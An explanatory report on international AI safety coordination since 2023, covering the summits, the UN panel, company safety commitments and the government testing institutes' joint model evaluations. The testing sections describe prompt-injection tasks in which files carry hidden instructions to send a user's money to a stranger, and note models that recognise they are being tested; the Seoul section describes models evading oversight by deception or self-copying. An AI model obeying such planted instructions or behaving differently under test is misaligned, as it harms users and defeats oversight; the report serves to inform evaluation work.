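# International coordination on AI safety since 2023: why it has stalled, and what an international agency or a partial agreement would need

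## What international coordination on AI safety is for

International coordination on AI safety is the effort by governments to jointly manage the dangers of the most capable AI systems, including their use in cyberattacks or biological weapons and their escape from operators' control. Most of the effort concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build with very large amounts of computing power, or compute. Since 2023 governments have set up a series of summits, a network of state testing institutes, a code of conduct within the G7 group of rich democracies, and a scientific panel and a dialogue at the United Nations. None of these can bind the United States or China, whose companies develop almost all the leading models. Whether that means coordination has stalled depends on what one expects it to do.

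### Why one country's rules may not be enough

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Some models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 experts that the General Assembly created to review the evidence, concluded that the developer of an open-weight model has almost no means of preventing misuse. Others can retrain the model for malicious purposes, and nobody can recall it. Theft of private weights has much the same effect. The thief can run a copy on foreign servers, where the developer can't monitor it and the developer's home country can't enforce its laws.

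An AI model can cause damage outside the country where it runs. A criminal in one country can use a model from a second to write software that shuts down hospitals in a third. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, says the governments behind it are acting together because no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

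Competition supplies a further argument. Suppose one government orders its companies to hold back a new model until outsiders have tested it. Companies elsewhere carry on. The cautious country loses sales and perhaps some military advantage, while the world is hardly safer, because a rival soon releases something similar. Each government might prefer that everyone slow down and still refuse to go first. Companies face the same problem. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, had called on developers to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the entrepreneur Elon Musk backed the idea, but none of them helped to work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

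This argument is weaker when a country has a long lead over its rivals, because it can then accept some delay. It is also weaker for rules that barely slow developers down, such as duties to guard model weights against theft or to report accidents. A government can impose these on its own developers without waiting for other countries. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that governments should handle nationally whatever they can, and that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders.

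Many governments have a more basic difficulty, which is that they cannot examine the models their citizens use. The United Nations Panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and it cited a UN count of 118 countries that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Such states may have no source of independent information except an international one. They also tend to want something besides safety. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. As Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, equipment and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. Even at a UN special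 summit on AI safety in Barbados that November, a fairer sharing of AI's benefits was part of the main message, by the Finnish government's account in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric...*

### Six jobs

An international arrangement on AI safety can do six different jobs.

1. Assess the science. The UN Panel published its first review of AI's capabilities, benefits and risks in July 2026.
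2. Set standards. A joint committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, writes technical standards for AI that companies in any country can adopt.
3. Test models. In 2024 the British and American government institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model before its release.
4. Share incident reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, keeps a public database of harmful events involving AI.
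5. Verify promises. If states agreed to limit the size of training runs, inspectors might compare the chips in a data centre with what its owner had declared.
6. Enforce promises. In 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran after it refused to suspend uranium enrichment.

Scientific assessment, standards, testing and incident sharing can all rely on information that companies and governments volunteer. Verification has to work even when a party wants to hide something, and enforcement requires someone to accept the losses that come with punishing a breach. These functions also depend on one another. For example, an inspector cannot confirm that a model falls below a danger threshold until governments have agreed on the threshold and on a test for it.

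At present they have agreed on neither. Leading companies decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to release, and the United Nations Panel noted that they do so without a standard evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves) or any outside check. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The tests can also mislead, because some models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Waiting for better evidence is risky too, because it may be too late to act by the time a danger is proven. The Panel called this an evidence dilemma.

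No existing forum does all six jobs, and the sections that follow place each forum on this list.

### Commitments, consensus and the veto

A binding commitment creates a legal duty under a treaty or a law. States usually sign a treaty first and then ratify it, each by its own constitutional procedure. The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it, and it binds only those that have joined. A voluntary commitment creates no legal duty, so a government or company that breaks one faces at most political or reputational damage.

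A treaty can be binding without providing for inspections or requiring much of its members. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding, but its members never created an inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. In July 2026 representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and Serbia, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had proposed the year before (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). The agreement is a treaty, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), but speakers at an expert meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the launch offered more optics than clear commitments.

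Most of what governments have agreed on AI safety is voluntary. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued another voluntary text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Voluntary texts are useful because governments can agree on them quickly and revise them as the technology changes, and legislators sometimes turn them into law later. The United Nations Panel favoured a mixture of binding and voluntary measures. It also counted more than 40 existing types of governance instrument and found that hardly anyone measures whether they work.

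The rules for reaching a decision matter as much as the legal form. A government that dislikes a summit declaration can leave it unsigned. UN negotiators more often seek consensus, in which the chair declares a text adopted if no participant formally objects. This is weaker than unanimous support, because a state may dislike a text and keep quiet, but it lets any one government hold out for softer wording. The final text therefore tends to be what the least willing participant will accept. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, can also decide by majority, but its resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations.

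The Security Council has stronger powers. It can order states to act and back the order with sanctions or force. A resolution needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members, and any permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States) can veto it by voting against it, unless it concerns procedure. The Council could in principle enforce an AI agreement against most governments, but China and the United States, which lead in frontier AI, could each veto any measure against themselves.

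### Who holds the means to build frontier AI

Computing power is the easiest of a developer's resources to count. The United Nations Panel reported that the United States hosts about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China about 15% and the rest of the world 10%. An AI supercomputer here means a single site with enough specialised chips to train large models.

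The Panel took these shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), whose data run to March 2025. The researchers estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but they consider the overall distribution broadly representative. The same data show China with about 40% at the start of 2022, and the researchers could not tell whether that was a real peak or a result of limited coverage.

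Location also leaves out who owns the machines and who uses them. A Chinese company can rent chips in another country through a cloud service, and an American one can build abroad. Newer estimates, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), count the chips in other ways. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in the field.)

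| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest known AI supercomputers, by location, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | Pilz and colleagues |
| AI compute since 2022, by where it ended up | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute at the end of 2025, by owner | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 | 35 | United Nations |

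The ownership figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips that smugglers brought into China despite American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips through 2025 amount to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit for comparing computing power. Epoch's middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Adding that amount would raise China's ownership share to roughly 8%, and the United States would still lead.

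Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, so a country's total compute is a poor guide to what a single developer can do. The two countries are much closer in their number of notable models than in any count of chips, although "notable" is a looser category than "frontier". Private firms produced 91% of those models, so a government that signs an agreement is mostly promising to control companies.

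Some states that build few frontier models still hold part of what is needed to build them. The United Nations Panel listed steps in the chip supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market. These steps include making the most advanced chip-printing machines (ASML, in the Netherlands) and manufacturing leading-edge chips (TSMC, in Taiwan).

### The multilateral forums from 2023 to December 2026

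Stokel-Walker traces the United Nations' steps since 2023, and Tanner and colleagues describe the crowded summer of 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | The UN Security Council holds its first meeting on AI. |
| October 2023 | The UN Secretary-General convenes a High-level Advisory Body on AI. |
| October 2023 | The G7 publishes the Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct for AI developers. |
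| November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. |
| May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom host the second summit, in Seoul. |
| September 2024 | UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact. |
| November 2024 | The International Network of AI Safety Institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco. |
| February 2025 | The OECD opens a reporting system for the G7 code. |
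| February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris. |
| July 2025 | China proposes WAICO. |
| August 2025 | The UN General Assembly establishes the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. |
| December 2025 | The United States launches Pax Silica, a group of states that cooperate on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. |
| December 2025 | The network of testing institutes changes its name. |
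| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. |
| June 2026 | G7 leaders meet AI executives at their summit in Évian, France. |
| July 2026 | The UN Panel publishes its preliminary report. |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva. |
| 16 July 2026 | Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement to establish WAICO. |
| 21 September 2026 | The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issue the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. |
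| 10 November 2026 | The Dutch government publishes the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. |
| 23 November 2026 | The UN Special Summit on AI Safety meets in Bridgetown, Barbados. |

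## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments take turns hosting the AI summits, which bring together heads of government, ministers and company executives for a few days. The summits have no underlying treaty or permanent secretariat, so each host largely decides what its summit is for.

### How a summit produces a text

A government becomes host by volunteering. Switzerland's cabinet, the Federal Council, confirmed on 28 January 2026 that it wanted the 2027 summit. The Swiss had prepared with India, then the host, and the final decision fell to the New Delhi meeting three weeks later, according to *AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The host also does most of the work. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs, has put its environment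 and transport ministry in charge of preparations, and will not let sponsors influence the agenda or the political results.

Officials settle the declaration before the leaders arrive. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, EU governments received a near-final draft, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It still had "XX" in place of the number of countries. In line with earlier summits, a footnote limited the statement to civil uses of AI, excluding military AI. One sentence changed after that date. Governments reported in the draft that they had worked towards a map of existing AI governance, but in the final text they only took note of discussions in other forums.

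The New Delhi draft changed even less. EU delegations received the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) eight days before the summit opened, with the letters A, B and C in place of the signatories. The published version differs almost only in spelling and grammar. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the declaration still came out a day later than expected. Since the wording was settled, the delay probably had more to do with collecting endorsements.

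Governments can sign a declaration after the summit ends, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration almost a year later. Once a summit is over, no one is responsible for checking what the signatories do, and the next host can decide whether to take up their promises.

### Four summits, five texts

Seoul produced separate texts for leaders and for ministers, so four summits yielded five main government texts. The European Union joined all of them.

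| Text | Countries | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 | yes | no | yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 | yes | no | yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | no | yes | no |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 | yes | yes | yes |

The British government called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Every country attending agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people fail to control them. They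 were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration made modest commitments. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop domestic policies "based on national circumstances", and to meet again. They also affirmed that developers of frontier models bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The declaration sets no deadline and does not require any government to pass a law. It matters because the United States and China signed the same description of the danger.

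Six months later in Seoul, governments were much more specific about that danger, but China did not join their agreement, although its officials attended the ministers' session (MLex, 2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the ministers' list. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, contains all the government texts. The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to non-state groups trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

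The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. This was the closest that any of the five texts came to a checkable promise. The leaders declared an ambition to link their safety institutes, which led to the network of government testing institutes that first met that November.

The final Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan to propose them. It has one short paragraph on safety, in which governments commend Bletchley and Seoul, note the voluntary commitments that companies made there, and pledge to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. The statement does not mention weapons or loss of control. The practical results were a platform to support AI in the public interest, an observatory of AI's energy use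 with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, ThePrint reported. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned against heavy regulation at the summit. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity and did not adequately address national security.

Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) also lists China, Russia and Iran as endorsers. Nolan gave a total of 88 countries and organisations two days after publication, the embassy lists 89, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* lists 91. The totals presumably differ because some endorsers joined late.

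The New Delhi declaration seems to contain nothing that a government would have objected to. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it, although "safety" appears about a dozen times in the Bletchley Declaration. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi text. The signatories recognise the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and take note of several optional projects, including a charter on access to AI resources and a shared library of testing tools called the Trusted AI Commons.

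Frontier companies made their own voluntary commitments at New Delhi to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates in the corridors had talked about loss of control and national security more urgently than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was glad of any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

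### Why the hosts widened the agenda

The summits' agenda widened beyond safety, and their names changed with it. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. The agenda began to widen at Seoul, where the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". France, with India as co-chair, argued for the wider agenda in terms of inequality. The Paris signatories stressed the urgency of helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, and their priorities included avoiding market concentration. India, the first host from the global South, based its declaration on the principle that AI fulfils its promise only when all of humanity shares the benefits.

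These reasons have substance. Governments put capacity-building ahead of safety in the UN's own consultation in 2026, and a country without frontier developers has little to contribute to a discussion of when OpenAI should stop a training run. But the hosts also had commercial reasons. After the New Delhi summit, Indian ministers expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years, and some policymakers told Nolan that the shift from governance to commerce had started in Paris.

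The record only partly supports the view that a summit must choose between a long list of signatories and a serious text about danger. Bletchley's text had the strongest language of the series, yet both the United States and China supported it. Seoul lost China's support even though the group was still small. The American administration also changed between Bletchley and Paris, and by New Delhi Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, was openly rejecting centralised oversight of AI. With the United States in that position, inviting fewer countries would hardly have produced agreed thresholds.

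The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity and ensuring that its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will shape the programme, and public consultations will precede the summit. The responsible minister, Albert Rösti, wants governance to be "operational" and developing countries to take part, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

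He has some encouragement to be practical. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace gathered opinions for *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) and found clear frustration with summits that agree on principles and then do not carry them out. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

### The International AI Safety Report

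The summits have made the most progress on assessing the science, the first of the six jobs an international arrangement can do. The countries at Bletchley commissioned a review of what researchers know about general-purpose AI. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit and the first full edition in time for Paris. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued an update on capabilities in October 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, because a yearly report was not keeping up with the technology. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026.

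Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and Turing Award winner, chairs the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one representative. The panel gave only technical feedback, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The report endorses no particular policy.

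At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and lets governments soften sentences, but they cannot easily disown the result. Without this step, Bengio's writers can publish quickly and say what they think the evidence shows, but no government has to accept it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well people can manage them. It concludes that AI has improved faster than many experts anticipated, that the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and that techniques for managing the risks are "improving but insufficient". Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the report makes no specific recommendations.

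Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the previous edition, declined to back this one. The 29 nominating countries he lists are the Bletchley signatories, including New Zealand, plus Mexico and minus the United States, so China is still among them. The report was published anyway, because no government holds a veto, but the shared assessment lacked the backing of the country with most of the frontier developers.

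The report's effect on the summits is hard to find. The ministers at Seoul noted the interim version by name and looked forward to the final one. The Paris and New Delhi texts do not mention the report, although its press release, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), said that the findings would inform the discussions in New Delhi. Since July 2026, the report has had a counterpart in the UN Panel, which answers to all member states.

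### What companies promised at Seoul

The most detailed promises of the whole series came from companies. On the first day of the Seoul summit the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, China's Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. (METR is a research group that evaluates AI models.) The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. Each company promised to:

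1. assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models come to them;
3. explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by protecting unreleased model weights;
4. lay down what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all;
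5. keep investing in its ability to do all this;
6. keep to these promises, with people and money assigned to them;
7. publish how it is carrying them out, unless that would increase risk or give away disproportionately sensitive commercial information;
8. explain what part outsiders play in judging its risks and its conduct.

Each company was to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. A company that later changed its approach was to explain why in public.

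Twelve of the 20 companies have published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI). Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 had not fully kept the promise. They included Meta and xAI, despite the documents both had published, and Mistral AI, which had published none.

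*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the quality of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes setting thresholds), treating them and governing the process. On each criterion, a company could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

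| Company | Overall | Risk analysis | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
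| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best practice of all 12 combined | 54% | 39% | 75% |

The median of 18% measures companies against a benchmark that is much stricter than the Seoul text and that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, so it is not the share of promises that companies kept. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54% (bottom row), which is a fairer test of what is feasible. Other reasons for caution are that the scoring takes judgement and that the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework. The researchers also scored the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

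Some of the findings bear directly on the Seoul commitments, under which it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Yet no company scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Companies also tend to keep discretion over whether to pause development, which weakens the fourth promise. Some frameworks have become looser without a clear justification, although the signatories had promised to explain such changes.

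Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its document. They give the example of xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds in tests of cyber skills, and the final framework, published that August, omitted the thresholds. xAI also released the model without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although it had committed to sharing such results.

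Outsiders can seldom establish whether AI companies follow their own safety rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies pay independent reviewers to check, and Anthropic and G42 have committed to commissioning such reviews.

The summits could not enforce the Seoul promise, but legislators have since made parts of it compulsory. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have duties under the EU's AI Act, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires them to submit a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. California requires large frontier developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Most of the leading American developers fall under these laws, but neither law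 applies to a Chinese developer that stays out of both markets.

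## The network of government AI testing institutes

Government testing is the closest thing to an outside check on AI companies. A few states have set up specialist institutes to do it, and the network that grew out of the Seoul summit has ten members. The network has made progress on how to test models, but it has no authority over what happens after a test.

### How an institute gets access to a model

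A testing institute starts with a question, such as whether a model can break into a computer network. Its researchers choose or write tasks that help answer it, run the model on them several times and grade the results. A fixed set of tasks that others can reuse is called a benchmark. If the model is already released, the testers need only an account, or a copy of the weights if the developer has published them. To test a model before release, they usually need the developer's consent.

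The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. MeriTalk reported that CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls all these agreements voluntary and says the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

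Under the May agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions are useful because a commercial model will normally refuse to help design a weapon. The refusal shows that the safeguard worked, but not whether the model has knowledge that someone could use by bypassing the safeguard or stealing the weights.

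On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that sets up a second route. Officials were to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners early access. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as requiring a licence or approval for new models. The order does not mention CAISI and gives NIST's director only a consulting role, although Davis Wright Tremaine thought the scheme might build on CAISI's existing tests.

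The administration settled the details of the tests by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests are.

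### Ten members

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Members can test Chinese open-weight models without permission, but they have no Chinese partner with whom to compare methods or discuss a model before its release.

The Network has no power over companies, so it cannot make them hand over a model or delay a release. Some members have more authority in their own jurisdictions, notably the EU, whose AI Office also helps enforce the AI Act. Members' researchers run tests together, compare results and write guidance, and they often meet alongside academic conferences. The United Kingdom, represented by its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has coordinated the group since December 2025.

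### Three institutes test the same model

The Network's first exercise showed why governments need to compare testing methods before comparing results. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B. They deliberately used familiar public benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SQuAD2.0 (a reading test in which some questions have no answer). The results appear in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

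| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples, but their first results differed by more than six percentage points. The teams exchanged code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long a response it allowed. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to within a fraction of a percentage point of the American one.

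The gap on the reading test came instead from how much effort each team put into drawing out the model's ability, which testers call elicitation, and no team had made a mistake. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The Americans told it to reason step by step and spent time refining their instructions, and their F1 score was more than nine points above the British one. (An F1 score measures how closely the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, here on a scale to 100.)

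If a regulation had applied to every model that scored above 80 on this test, the American institute would have found that it covered Llama, and the other two would have found that it did not. The three institutes concluded that testers should report a range of scores under different levels of effort, and should agree on methods and register them before testing begins.

They put some of this into practice in the second exercise, in February 2025, by agreeing on common prompts for the cybersecurity tests at the start. This saved time later, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The main part of the exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. A language model used as an automated grader rated the answers about equally safe across languages. Human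 reviewers then found errors in its grading, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi, for which less training data may exist.

### Testing agents in nine languages

The third exercise, which the Network presented in Vancouver in July 2025, moved from chatbots to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over several steps. All ten members except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

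One half of the exercise, led by Singapore, concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The teams proceeded as follows.

1. They assembled 156 tasks in English, mostly from public benchmarks, and wrote 132 simulated tools such as a mock email service. Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks.
2. They translated tasks and tools into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.
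3. Singapore ran two unnamed models on every task, a larger one with private weights (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B).
4. Two other models graded each run from start to finish, including the agent's reasoning and its use of tools.
5. People with expertise in each language graded the same runs, and the teams compared their verdicts with the automated ones.

The tasks came in three kinds. In some, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were innocent requests that the agent could cause harm by carrying out carelessly, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contained a password.

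Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, and between 33% and 57% depending on the language. Model B averaged 23%. Together, the two models did slightly better in English, passing about 40% of the tasks, but this advantage did not hold for both models or for every kind of task.

These pass rates are a poor measure of danger, because incompetence could make an agent either fail or pass. On innocent tasks, graders failed agents that could not work their tools, and such breakdowns were common, at around 30% in English. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team, which handled Farsi, attributed this to the models being worse at following Farsi instructions of any kind. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of it improves.

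The two automated graders often disagreed with the human verdict, one on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually more lenient than the humans. For instance, they classified a user's request that an agent move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Another difficulty was that some agents seemed to realise they were in a simulation. One agent was asked to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. It did so, and added a warning to use such simulations responsibly.

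In the other half of the exercise, the British, Australian and EU teams gave two open-weight models hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the score. Most had little effect. Raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments) added almost no successes. Increasing the randomness of the output made one model worse and barely affected the other.

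Faults in the test may have mattered more. On the easier benchmark, a keyword search found signs of trouble with the test computer, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, and that error caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues think such faults may have led them to underestimate the models, which is worse than overestimating them in a test of dangerous abilities. They also caution that they tested only two models and that their figures had wide margins of uncertainty.

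### The 2026 best-practice document

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists several fairly basic principles that members had agreed on by February 2026: decide what a test is for before running it, describe the method well enough for others to repeat it, state the uncertainty, and check how a model performs in different languages. Members had not agreed on what to test first when money and staff are short, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, or how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it.

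In July the Network met in Seoul and released its first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), published under the initials of its present name. The guidance is for independent evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests, and much of it addresses problems from the joint exercises. Under the guidance, evaluators should always use the same scoring for every model they compare. They may vary prompts and settings to find the best each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and they should record what they tried.

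Under the guidance, testers should also split the test questions, as a rule of thumb using 70% to 80% to refine their prompts and keeping the rest for the final score. Otherwise the prompts may work only on the questions used to refine them. Testers should also check automated grades against human judgement on a sample, and read transcripts for signs that a model cheated or knew it was being tested.

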